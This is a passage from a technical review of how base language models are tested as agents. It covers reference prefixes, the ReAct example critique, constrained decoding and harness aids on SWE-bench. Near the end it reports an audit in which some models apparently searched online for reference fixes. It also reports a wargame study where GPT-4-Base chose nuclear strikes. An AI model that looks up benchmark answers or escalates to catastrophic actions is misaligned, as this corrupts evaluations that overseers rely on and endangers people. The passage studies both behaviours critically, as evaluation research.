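| 3 steps | 33.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 59.0 |
| 3 steps, second source | 34.0 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 56.0 |

Three steps raised pass@1 by 9 points for Qwen and 14 for MiMo. Each score has a standard error of several points, but both models improved at every length and on both measures, so the gain is very probably real. Changing the source of the prefixes moved the scores by at most 3 points, which is within the noise.

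Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes began to contain parts of the reference fix, though they might have raised the scores further. A strong agent often needs only a few steps to find a bug and start on the repair, so a prefix slightly longer than needed to show the format can reveal part of the answer. A fixed length is also a crude limit, because three steps may only list directories in one trajectory but already display the faulty function in another.

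In the invented stats.py episode, suppose that a stronger agent lists the files, searches them for "median" and prints stats.py. The prefix then contains no part of the fix, so it would pass a check for leaked solutions. But the faulty line is already in the base model's context, so the model only has to correct it. In a project with hundreds of files, finding that line can be much of the work. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their prefixes may reveal the project's structure or open potentially relevant files.

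Yu and colleagues take the method to its extreme. They replay a successful trajectory and run the task's tests after each step that changes the code. The first step at which the tests pass is the decisive step:

T* = min { T : the tests pass after step T }

The base model receives everything before T* and takes over from there. With 32 attempts per prefix, some base models solved more than 80% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Yu and colleagues use this result to compare checkpoints and do not present it as a rate of unaided success. By T*, another model has already explored the code and diagnosed the problem, and has sometimes made part of the repair. A three-step prefix falls somewhere between this extreme and a cold start, depending on the task.

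### Do the examples do the work?

The strongest evidence that examples can carry a result comes from a re-examination of ReAct. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, noticed that both examples in each ALFWorld prompt had the same task type as the game to be played. A model that had to heat an object had just read two episodes about heating objects. They replaced one or both examples with episodes of a different type and obtained these success rates, in per cent:

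| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the same type | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Neither of the same type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

With no example of the right type, every model almost always failed. GPT-3.5-Instruct also did worse in two tests whose examples showed the commands it needed. When it saw examples of putting one object somewhere and had to do the same with two, its success rate dropped from 52% to 9%. When it saw examples of heating an object, which include picking it up and putting it down, and only had to put an object somewhere, the rate dropped from 18% to 0%. These results count against the explanation that the models failed because they never saw a necessary command, even though ReAct's prompt introduces the game mainly through its examples.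 Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the examples and not reasoning about the task.

It is also unclear how much the thoughts in the examples help. Replacing them with filler left the three GPT models performing about as well or better, although Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%. This seems to conflict with the 2022 results, where removing the thoughts lowered PaLM-540B's best score from 71% to 45%. However, the two tests differ, because filler keeps the alternating format of thought and action that removal eliminates.

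The critique covers one game and four post-trained models, and the results for GPT-4 and Claude Opus rest on only 60 games. The four models also did worse with ReAct's original examples than might be expected, perhaps because chat models are poorly suited to a prompt written as a document to continue. GPT-4 solved 23.3% of its games, far below the 57% that PaLM-540B averaged two years earlier. These figures therefore don't measure how much a base model would lose. A base model might depend on similar examples even more, because it hasn't been trained to follow the task statement.

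The critique applies more strongly to ASAP, because a reference prefix comes from the task itself rather than merely resembling it. Qin and colleagues have several replies, but each answers less of the critique than it seems to.

The comparison is fair in that every model received the same prefix, but some models can benefit from it more than others. MiMo's lead over Qwen grew from 4 points with no prefix to 9 with a three-step prefix. MiMo typically failed by continuing to explore without ever making an edit, so a prefix that already contains some of the exploration could help it more than it helps a model that edits readily.

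The ranking also stayed the same at every prefix length and with both sources. However, the test compared only two models, and a 4-point lead on 100 tasks could be due to chance. Their order isn't firm either, since Qwen came out slightly ahead on the full set of 500 tasks when OpenHands replaced SWE-agent.

The second set of prefixes shows that the result does not depend on one author's style. It cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of navigation, because both sets came from capable agents working on the same tasks, and these agents would tend to open the same files.

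The most convincing reply is that both models solved about a quarter of the tasks with no prefix, so most of their score does not depend on one. But Qwen and MiMo were the two strongest of the six base models in the study, which did not test the other four without a prefix. Yu and colleagues used a different harness to run six base models on SWE-bench Verified from the task statement alone, and five of them solved nothing. The exception was again Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved 20.2%, a result they attribute to its familiarity with agent-formatted text. One of the five was DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%.

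Even weaker base models can complete some tasks without demonstrations. Oh and colleagues included none in their harness, and base models still had some success on all three of their benchmarks. Those tasks are shorter than software repairs and come with a full list of tools. Demonstrations seem to matter most when an episode is long and the prompt does not explain how to proceed.

### A control with unrelated tasks

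An additional experiment could separate the two things that a reference prefix supplies. It would run each base model under three conditions: with no prefix, with three steps from an unrelated task in another project, and with three steps from the task itself. The unrelated steps would stand under their own task heading, so that the model does not try to continue them, and the real task would then start from its first step. Two differences give the answer:

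- score with unrelated steps − score with no prefix = the value of seeing the format and the tools
- score with the task's own steps − score with unrelated steps = the value of information about this task

The separation would be imperfect, because steps from the task itself also leave the model fewer steps to complete, and an unrelated example may distract it. The experiment would also need more than 100 tasks, because the total gain to be divided is only 9 to 14 points and the standard error of each score is between 3 and 5 points. Running all 500 tasks would reduce that error to about 2 points.

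Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison on AppWorld with GPT-4o, a post-trained model. Its success rate was 35.1% with no example, 58.9% with one randomly chosen trajectory, and 61.0% or 64.0% with a similar one, depending on how they measured similarity. Most of the gain came from having any example, and the difference between random and similar examples is small enough to be noise on 168 tasks. The random trajectories did come from the same set of apps, and GPT-4o had far less to learn about format than a base model does. Still, the result suggests the opposite of the ALFWorld critique, so the outcome for base models is hard to predict.

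Another check takes less compute because it needs few new runs. SWE-bench Verified includes the reference fix for every task, so a tester can see which prefixes include a step that opens a file the fix changes. If the gain over starting without a prefix is concentrated in those tasks, the prefix is mostly helping the model find the right file. The tester has to compare each task's scores with and without the prefix, because tasks where the right file is easy to find are probably easier anyway.

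Until someone has done this, a score with a reference prefix is best read as the rate at which a base model finishes work that a stronger agent began. To measure what the model can do alone, evaluators should also run it without a prefix and report both scores.

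## Can constrained decoding guarantee valid actions?

Constrained decoding guarantees only that an action is well formed. At every token, the program running the model blocks any continuation that would break the required format, whereas consistent markup and demonstrations only make a well-formed action likely. Blocking tokens also changes which valid action the model produces, and the change can be large for a model that often gets the format wrong, as many base models do.

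### From a schema to a token mask

A developer first describes the permitted outputs formally, for example with a regular expression (a pattern for strings), a grammar or a JSON schema. Software compiles the description into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state stands for a position in the format, such as "inside a number" or "just after an argument's name". Generation then repeats four steps:

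1. The model computes a probability P(a) for every token a.
2. The program looks up V_s, the set of tokens that the current state s allows.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1.
4. It samples a token and moves the automaton to the next state.

The new probability of an allowed token is therefore:

P̃(a) = P(a) / (sum of P over all tokens in V_s)

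*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates token masking with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model then samples ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain allowed. If it samples "1" instead, every token except "A" remains allowed.

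A token belongs in V_s only if a valid ending is still reachable after it. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. Excluding dead states prevents the model from reaching a point where no token is legal, but it doesn't ensure that the model finishes. A text argument can continue until it hits the harness's token limit, which leaves an unclosed string and an invalid call.

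Checking the whole vocabulary at every step is slow, since even GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf avoid this by precomputing the allowed tokens for each state, so finding them takes a single lookup on average.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot track brackets nested to any depth, as JSON in general allows. A pushdown automaton can, because it has a stack to which each opening bracket adds an entry and from which each closing bracket removes one. The allowed tokens then depend on the stack as well as the state, and there are infinitely many possible stacks. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that a finite automaton can recognise the stacks for which a given token is allowed. This makes precomputed masks possible again, and generation runs at close to its unconstrained speed. Many tool calls don't need a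 stack, because their schemas limit the depth of nesting.

The tokens a model produces also complicate constrained decoding, because their boundaries often differ from those of the characters and symbols in a grammar. In an example from Willard and Louf, the single token "oo(" completes the function name "foo" and opens its argument list. The same string can also have several tokenisations. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, point out that three opening brackets can be one token, two or three. If a mask permits only an unusual split, the model has to produce token sequences unlike those in its training data. Geng and colleagues put spaces between the brackets to force a particular split, a workaround they call unprincipled.

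The guarantee fails if such cases are handled incorrectly. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that other tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs, so a harness should still validate each call before running it.

### Free reasoning, constrained action

Only an agent's action needs a fixed format, and imposing one on its reasoning can make the reasoning worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five post-trained models on a range of tasks under looser and stricter formats. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks, while JSON mode, a setting that forces valid JSON, often helped with classification. Parsing errors do not explain the lower scores. When Llama 3 8B Instruct had to join the last letters of several words, only 0.15% of its JSON answers failed to parse, yet it scored 38 points lower than with free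 text.

Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. GPT-4o mini scored 76.0% on this task in JSON mode, 83.1% in free text and 86.1% with an enforced schema. On school mathematics problems, it scored 94.6% in free text and 91.7% with the schema. These gaps between schema and free text are no larger than the variation between differently worded prompts. *Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply on the blog of a company that sells structured-generation software, disputes the finding that structured generation lowers performance. Tam and colleagues tested no base models, so their results are at most a reason for caution.

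Agent designers can largely avoid the dispute by constraining only the action. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, which switches the constraint on. The opening tag of an action in an agent's record could serve as the trigger.

*Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents ToolDec, a complete version of this design for tool use. ToolDec reads a tool's machine-readable documentation and builds a small automaton for each parameter. One part of the automaton accepts only the parameter's name, and the other accepts only values of the right type. In a flight search, for example, the value for the number of adults must consist of digits followed by a comma. The automaton can skip optional parameters but not required ones. A tree of all the tool names restricts the model to tools that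 exist, and further states can enforce ReAct's alternation of thought and action. While the model writes a thought, the decoder can allow any token in the vocabulary.

A mask is more useful for some kinds of action than others. An automaton would prevent many errors in a call with a fixed list of parameters. A shell command can be almost any string, so a mask between `<bash>` and `</bash>` would do little more than ensure that the block closes. A grammar for shell syntax would prevent an unmatched quotation mark, but not a path to a nonexistent file.

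### How much better do scores get?

Zhang and colleagues tested ToolDec on ToolEval, a benchmark with over 10,000 public web services. Without ToolDec, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, made syntax errors on 92.5% to 100% of the tasks and passed none. ToolDec removed all the errors and raised the pass rate to between 26% and 50.5%, depending on the task set and search method. About half or more of the tasks still failed, even though every call was valid. A pass is also weak evidence of success, because ToolEval only requires the model to reach an answer within the step limit.

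ToolDec was also tested on LLaMA-7B, which the paper describes as instruction-tuned in one place and pre-trained in another. The original LLaMA models it cites were base models. On 68 arithmetic problems, ToolDec cut the syntax error rate from 27.9% to zero and raised accuracy from 6% to 13.2%, a gain of about five problems. On a test of choosing the correct relation from 234 options, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 42.4%. Random guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time, so the mask let the model use knowledge it already had.

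The clearest evidence on base models comes from Geng and colleagues. They gave LLaMA models four or eight worked examples per prompt and tested them with and without a grammar on three language tasks: extracting facts from a text, choosing which database entry a name refers to, and drawing a sentence's syntax tree. The results, in per cent, were:

| Task and measure | LLaMA-7B, free | LLaMA-7B, constrained | LLaMA-33B, free | LLaMA-33B, constrained |
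|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, F1 | 11.9 | 23.5 | 17.5 | 36.0 |
| Names, accuracy | 37.4 | 77.2 | 54.1 | 80.3 |
| Syntax trees, F1 | 28.1 | 45.8 | 42.9 | 54.6 |
| Syntax trees, share valid | 54.3 | 100 | 64.2 | 100 |

F1 combines how many of the model's items are correct with how many of the correct items it found. The grammar improved every score. On fact extraction, it also helped base models more than chat-tuned ones. LLaMA-13B rose from 12.9% to 30.6%, while the chat-tuned Vicuna-13B rose from 14.4% to 26.1%. The method has limits, since all the syntax trees were valid but scored lower than those of specialised parsers, which score above 95% on the same measure.

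Some of the improvement on names came from information in the grammar. LLaMA-33B reached 68.2% when the grammar allowed any of about 470,000 database entries, and 80.3% when it listed only the candidates for the name in question, usually a few dozen. An agent's grammar can reveal information in the same way. If it accepts only files that exist in the project, the model no longer has to find out which files there are.

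A smaller example from Willard and Louf shows that a valid output can be wrong. They prompted GPT2-medium, a base model with 355 million parameters, for Noam Chomsky's year of birth and allowed only four-digit years beginning with 19. The model generated 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

None of these experiments ran a base model through a long agentic episode. Based on their results, masking would likely raise scores on tests with strict tool schemas, but they don't show by how much.

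### How masking changes the choice

The mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid ending, not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose that an agent has two tools, search_flights and list_bookings, and a user asks which hotel they have booked. The base model begins with "search_" 90% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it continues to a tool that does not exist, such as search_hotels. It writes list_bookings, the right call, 10% of the time. The possible procedures give these results:

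| Call | Free sampling | Free sampling, valid calls only | Token-by-token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_flights | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| list_bookings | 10% | 92% | 10% |
| A tool that does not exist | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Without the mask, list_bookings would account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or 92%, of the model's valid calls. The mask permits both openings, so the model still starts with "search_" 90% of the time. It must then continue with "flights", the only legal continuation, however low its probability. As a result, 90% of the masked calls are wrong, although all of them are valid.

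Park and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the goal of avoiding this distortion. Outputs should always satisfy the grammar, and their relative probabilities should match the model's own. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains the correction with a quantity called expected future grammaticality. For a partial text w, this is the probability c(w) that free sampling from w will end in a valid output. The correct probability for the next token a is:

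P*(a | w) = P(a | w) × c(w followed by a) / c(w)

For "search_" this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or 8%. Masking effectively sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, even one the model would almost never write.

If a masked run and a free run use the same random draws, they produce the same tokens until the free run picks a forbidden one. So if a share v of the model's free outputs is valid, masking distorts at most a share 1 − v of them. In the pretraining run of Qin and colleagues, valid tool calls rose from 79.8% for the first-stage checkpoint to 97.1% for the second. By this rough measure, a mask would have changed at most about a fifth of the calls at the first checkpoint and about 3% at the second. The distortion in the invented example is so severe because only 10.9% of the free calls are valid.

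### Sampling without the distortion

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the program lets the model write freely, discards invalid outputs and tries again. The valid outputs keep exactly the relative probabilities the model gave them. At a validity rate of v, this takes 1/v attempts on average, which is 1.03 at 97.1% validity, 1.25 at 79.8% and about 9 in the example. It becomes impractical when outputs are long and almost never valid.

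Importance sampling keeps the mask and corrects for it afterwards. At each token, the program records the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. The output's weight is the product of these totals. In the example, search_flights gets a weight of 0.01, because the mask forced "flights", and list_bookings gets a weight of 1. Multiplying each weight by how often the call occurs under masking gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the model's original probabilities. However, an agent has to carry out one call at each step, so the program would need to draw several candidates and choose among them according to their weights.

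Park and colleagues describe the exact problem as intractable in general. Their approximate algorithm, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), is unrelated to the ASAP harness. It starts as ordinary masking, records which paths are invalid, and subtracts their probability from later draws, so its outputs gradually approach the correct distribution. If search_hotels alone accounted for 0.85 of the 0.9 probability on "search_", finding it invalid once would leave 0.05 there, and the chance of that opening would fall from 90% to 33%. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp can be about as slow as rejection sampling when errors are common, because the number of different errors grows exponentially with output length.

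Other methods search more widely. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two of them. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial outputs and periodically resamples it, and Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly revises complete outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) instead learns a correction for each grammar from 1,000 unconstrained outputs, so most of the work happens before generation.

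Developers can also train the model to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and raises the scores of constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing generation. Such training is useful in a product but unsuitable for testing a base model because it changes the weights.

### Choosing from a list of actions

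Before general grammar tools became common, some agents chose from a fixed list of actions. SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers published in 2022, used the base model PaLM to score every skill that the robot had. The score was a product of two estimates:

score(skill) = P(description of the skill | instruction and steps so far) × P(the skill succeeds in the current situation)

The language model supplied the first factor, and a separately trained model supplied the second. A sensible step therefore scored low if the robot could not carry it out. The result measures the combined system, because the second factor can rule out many of the language model's mistakes.

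Scoring complete actions avoids the distortion that masking causes. In the example, the two valid calls have probabilities 0.009 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the correct 8% and 92%. But the model has to score every action on a list, and open-ended actions such as search queries and code edits cannot be listed. On WebShop, scoring would work for the clicks but not for the keyword searches.

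Likelihood scores also favour short actions, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a call's first token has a probability of 90% and each of the next 25 has a probability of 80%, the whole call has a probability of about 0.3%, so a one-token command with a probability of 1% would score higher.

Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding can favour short outputs when it searches for the most probable one. On fact extraction, LLaMA-13B's top output was always an empty string, because stopping immediately was more likely than any particular list of facts. The chat-tuned Vicuna-13B gave a non-empty top output 46% of the time. Dividing the score by a high enough power of the output's length solved the problem for LLaMA-13B. An agent harness that picks the most probable action could also favour a short submit command over a long edit. Ordinary sampling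 does not have this bias, because all the possible edits together can be far more likely than submitting.

Instead of constraining the decoding, Huang and colleagues let GPT-3 and Codex, both base models, write each household step in their own words in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022). A second model then chose the allowed action closest in meaning, and that action replaced the original step in the prompt. This mapping let many more plans run in the simulator, but human judges found fewer of them correct. The mapping always returns an action, even if nothing on the list fits, and it may score "open the fridge" as similar to "close the fridge". Some errors and successes therefore come from the mapping, not the base model.

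### Lenient parsing and retries

The two base-model harnesses of 2026, ASAP and the one by Oh and colleagues, use none of these methods and parse free text instead. Parsing works with any server that completes text, whereas masking needs access to the token probabilities or a server with masking built in. Parsing also preserves the model's choice of action, as long as the parser only corrects notation, such as a missing final bracket. A parser that replaces an unknown tool name with the nearest known one is mapping actions, as Huang and colleagues did.

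Retries can also preserve the relative probabilities of valid calls. If the harness discards an invalid call and samples again from the same prompt, it is doing rejection sampling, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. If it instead adds an error message to the record, the model has new information. That may help more, but the score then also depends on how the model responds to the message.

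Masking would be most useful where free text forces a compromise, such as the lower temperature Oh and colleagues chose on BFCL to get parseable calls. A mask would have let them keep the higher temperature, and so more varied rollouts, without any malformed calls. A fair test would run the same base models on BFCL with and without the mask at both temperatures and compare pass@1 and pass@32. If the mask mainly corrects notation, both scores should rise at the higher temperature. If it mostly forces the models into calls they would rarely choose, the share of valid calls would rise much more than the share of solved tasks.

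A valid call written in free text shows that the model picked up the notation from the prompt or its training data. Under a mask, validity shows nothing about the model's skill, because even a network with random weights would write valid calls. A tester who uses a mask can still estimate v, the share of outputs that would have been valid without it, by averaging the importance weights over many masked outputs. In the example, the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9%.

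Valid tool calls are a poor indicator of whether an agent can finish its task, even when the calls are generated as free text. At the end of the second pretraining stage in Qin and colleagues' run, 97.1% of tool calls were valid, but only 36.3% of trajectories produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and 10.2% solved the task. A perfect mask could have repaired at most the remaining 2.9% of calls, so most of the failures must have come from what the model did with valid calls.

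## What goes wrong during an episode, and how far may the harness help?

Base models that write valid tool calls still fail in a few recurring ways. Some submit before changing any file, some keep repeating the same command, and some keep reading files without making an edit. Others fix the code but never declare the task finished. A harness can counter these failures with hints, limits and rules, but each aid takes over a decision from the model, so the score then partly measures the harness.

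### How two base models fail

Qin and colleagues analysed 300 trajectories from each of two base models, three for each of the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A patch is the set of changes the agent leaves in the code, and an empty patch contains no changes.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that solved the task | 33.0% | 42.0% |
| Attempts with an empty patch | 24.3% | 33.7% |
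| Non-empty patches that were right | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| Attempts that the harness ended for repetition | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Failed patches that broke working features | 44 | 20 |
| Failed patches that left the product code unchanged | 19 | 5 |
| Median size of a failed patch | 16 lines | 11 lines |

Qwen readily edits code, but its edits are often wrong. It tends to change the wrong layer of the code, implement only part of the required behaviour, or alter more than it needs to. MiMo's patches are smaller and more often right, but MiMo is more likely to keep exploring until the episode ends.

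The success rate is the product of two shares:

pass@1 = (share of attempts with a non-empty patch) × (share of those patches that are right)

This gives 0.757 × 0.436 = 33% for Qwen and 0.663 × 0.633 = 42% for MiMo. If Qwen's patches were as accurate as MiMo's, it would solve 48% of the tasks, a gain of 15 points. MiMo would also reach 48%, a gain of about 6 points, if it left as few empty patches as Qwen. That estimate is probably too high, because the tasks on which MiMo never makes an edit are likely to be harder than average. A hint to start editing mainly addresses MiMo's weakness, so it could change the comparison between the two models.

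Both models also recover poorly from their mistakes. On the full benchmark, Qwen made a valid new edit after only 32% of failed tests, and MiMo after 28%.

A model may also repair the code correctly but fail to declare the task finished. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from task success, counting a run as a valid completion if it ends normally and leaves something the evaluator can grade, whether or not the answer is right. On the full benchmark, both base models solved the task more often than they submitted. Even if every submission was correct, about 40% of Qwen's successes and 29% of MiMo's came from episodes that the model never declared finished. Grading whatever remains in the project is a reasonable way to test whether a model can repair code, but it doesn't show how often the model failed to declare that it was done.

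### What the recovery hints do

ASAP has two recovery rules:

- If the model submits before making an effective edit, the harness rejects the submission and adds a short hint that it should edit at least one source file first. If the model submits again without an effective edit, the harness accepts the empty patch and ends the episode.
- If the model repeats an action without making progress, the harness skips the repeated action and adds a short hint to try a different approach. If the model falls into the same pattern again, the harness ends the episode.

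Each hint appears at most once per episode, and the harness never supplies a command or an edit for the task. Neither rule catches a model that keeps reading different files, so only the step limit ends such an episode.

Qin and colleagues tested different formats and prefixes but never ran ASAP without its hints, so they did not measure how much the hints add to the scores. Their existing records could show this for the hint given after the harness rejects an empty patch. An empty patch cannot fix a bug, so every success after such a rejection depends on the hint, and subtracting these successes gives the score without it. Measuring the effect of the repetition hint would require new runs, because a model might have broken out of the loop by itself.

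Yu and colleagues intervene more strongly. Their harness takes over a successful trajectory just before the decisive step and adds a line telling the model that it has investigated enough and must now make a single edit to the project's code. Without this line, base models tend to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduces the bug. The harness also writes the first characters of the action, so the model has to continue from inside a tool call. In a test on eight prefixes, writing these characters raised the share of outputs that the harness could parse from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the project from 10% to 27%. Letting the model write a short plan first lowered the parseable share from 56% to 38%.

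These aids suit Yu and colleagues' question of whether a model can write the fix once another agent has done the groundwork. They would invalidate a test of whether a model stops investigating at the right time, because the harness makes that decision, so MiMo's main weakness would largely disappear from the results.

### Limits and settings that move a score

A step limit also favours some models over others. A tight limit hurts a model that explores for a long time before it edits, while a generous one gives it more chances but uses more compute. Observations need a limit too, because a long test log can push the task description out of a short context window, but cutting the log can remove the one line that explains the failure.

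A low cap on generated tokens can cause failures that look like formatting problems. When Yu and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per step, 95% of outputs hit the cap and broke off in the middle of a command. Raising the cap to 1,024 increased the share of outputs that the harness could parse from 68% to 80%.

Temperature involves a similar trade-off. At a low temperature, a model that has issued the same command twice will probably issue it a third time, because it continues the pattern in the record. At a high temperature, the model writes more malformed calls. ASAP samples at 0.7, and Yu and colleagues sample at 0.6. Qin and colleagues kept the temperature and the step limit fixed, so the effect of either on ASAP's scores is unknown.

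Some failures have nothing to do with the model. Yu and colleagues saw one model score zero while its server was overloaded and 34.7% in a clean rerun. Each refused request had left a trajectory that looked like an ordinary failed attempt. Their harness now keeps its request rate below the server's limit and discards empty results from overloaded periods. It also reports an unreadable turn as an error instead of an empty action, which the agent program would treat as the end of the episode.

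### When is the harness solving the task?

A harness can do so much that the model hardly matters. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark where an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and cleans them. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the model only had to fill in a few slots. The scoring was also at fault, because it checked only the submission's form, not its content. When the researchers let the models make these decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. Making only one of the two changes did not give a usable ranking.

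*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of harness help, in which Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote a program that played 16 single-player text games without calling a model. The program earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.2-High. Gemini-2.5-Flash deserves credit for writing the program, but the program's score does not measure how well any model chooses moves during a game.

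Zhang, Motaali and colleagues offer a usable criterion: the harness must leave to the model the decisions that the benchmark is said to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator can either return those decisions to the model or present the score as a property of the whole system. The acceptable amount of help therefore depends on what the score is used to claim. ASAP leaves the search for the cause, the edits and the tests mostly to the base model, so its scores support claims that the model can carry a started repair through to a working patch. They are weaker evidence that it can start an investigation, escape a loop or stop at the right time, because the prefix, the hints and the grading rule help with those.

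### Tests for the harness's share

The simplest test is to run the harness with no model, or with a program that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, because the correct outcome of many tasks is to leave the database unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, such an agent would score zero because the bug would remain. To check a harness that replays another agent's steps, Yu and colleagues replay the trajectory through the decisive step, let the model generate nothing, and confirm that the result is exactly the recorded fix. This shows that the replay is accurate before any model takes over.

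A much weaker model in the same harness, with the same prefixes and hints, gives a more informative baseline. If it scores nearly as well as a strong model, the aids account for most of the strong model's score. ASAP passes a lenient version of this test. Gemma4-26B-A4B, the weakest of the six base models in the study, solved 7.1% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, while MiMo solved 37.7% with the same kinds of aid. The aids alone therefore probably solve few tasks, though they may help a strong model more than a weak one. A model with a few hundred million parameters would be a stricter baseline.

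Evaluators can also remove one aid at a time, but this can mislead when two aids do the same job. For example, a reference prefix and a submission hint may both prevent an early submission, so removing either one might have little effect, while removing both might have a large one. Evaluators therefore also need a run with no aids. They also need to check that each difference exceeds the variation between repeated runs, a comparison that *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds missing from earlier work on harnesses. The same paper cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a low score after removing an aid may only mean that the remaining parts no longer work together.

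### Did the models look up the answers?

A model with internet access could find the original bug report or its published fix. Qin and colleagues searched the commands in 24,000 trajectories, 4,000 from each of six base models, for attempts to use the network. They found such attempts in 144 trajectories, or 0.6%. In only 17, or 0.07% of all trajectories, did the model seem to be looking for a reference solution, and in 41 it looked for documentation.

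Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest rates, with network attempts in 2.15% of its trajectories and apparent searches for a solution in 0.23%. Even if every one of those searches had turned a failure into a success, they would have added only 0.23 points to its pass@1, so looking up answers online cannot explain the scores. The audit does not cover solutions memorised during pretraining, which would leave no trace in a model's commands.

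### GPT-4-Base in a wargame

In software repair, the document that a base model continues mostly affects how well the model works, but in other tasks it can also affect what kind of action the model takes. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model controlled all eight nations and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences each day.

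The neutral scenario begins without an attack, although the nations' descriptions include rivalries and territorial ambitions. Over ten runs, nuclear strikes made up 7.1% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, the only base model in the study. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear strikes for about 0.2% of their actions, and the post-trained GPT-4 never chose one in any scenario.

The prompt suited chat models. It assigned the model a role, listed the actions and asked for a JSON reply with private reasoning followed by the chosen actions. GPT-4-Base had a smaller context window, so its prompt left out the history of past actions and it had to rely on the daily summaries. Removing the history from the prompts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 did not significantly change how far they escalated, but the base model may have responded differently.

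Some of the model's replies read more like continuations of a text than decisions. In one, the reasoning repeated the prompt's instruction to write down private thoughts. In another, it was the opening text of *Star Wars*, followed by a defence agreement and peace talks. The model wrote "I just want to have peace in the world" before one full nuclear attack.

Two of the 27 actions are nuclear strikes, so a player choosing uniformly at random would pick one 7.4% of the time, close to the base model's 7.1%. The comparison is rough, because a nation needs nuclear weapons before it can strike and the model did not choose all actions equally often. Still, Rivera and colleagues describe its choices as much closer to an even spread than those of the other models. The rate also depends on the actions on offer. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a later crisis simulation, ten of the 30 options are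 on the nuclear rungs of the escalation ladder, though some are only signals or threats, so a random player would choose one of these ten a third of the time.

In the study, GPT-4-Base, given this document, chose catastrophic actions far more often than the post-trained models. That is a good reason not to connect such a system to anything dangerous. It does not show that the model has a stable disposition towards violence, because the same result could come from a model that barely distinguishes between the options, or from one that continues a tense geopolitical text the way such texts often develop.

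Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the document. They could add peaceful options to the list, or present the same decisions once as the minutes of a cautious foreign ministry and once as a thriller. The results would suggest indiscriminate choice if the rate of nuclear actions changed with the share of nuclear options, and imitation if it changed with the genre. Only a rate that stayed high across many framings would suggest a stable tendency. Rivera and colleagues tested several prompt changes, but only on post-trained models. Removing the nations' goals significantly reduced GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions, so the document affected at least one post-trained model's behavior too.

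## How well do base models perform in such harnesses?

The best open base models now complete between a quarter and two fifths of realistic agentic tasks in a single attempt when the harness suits them. Post-trained models usually do much better in one attempt, but some base models solve more tasks than their post-trained versions when both can try each task many times.

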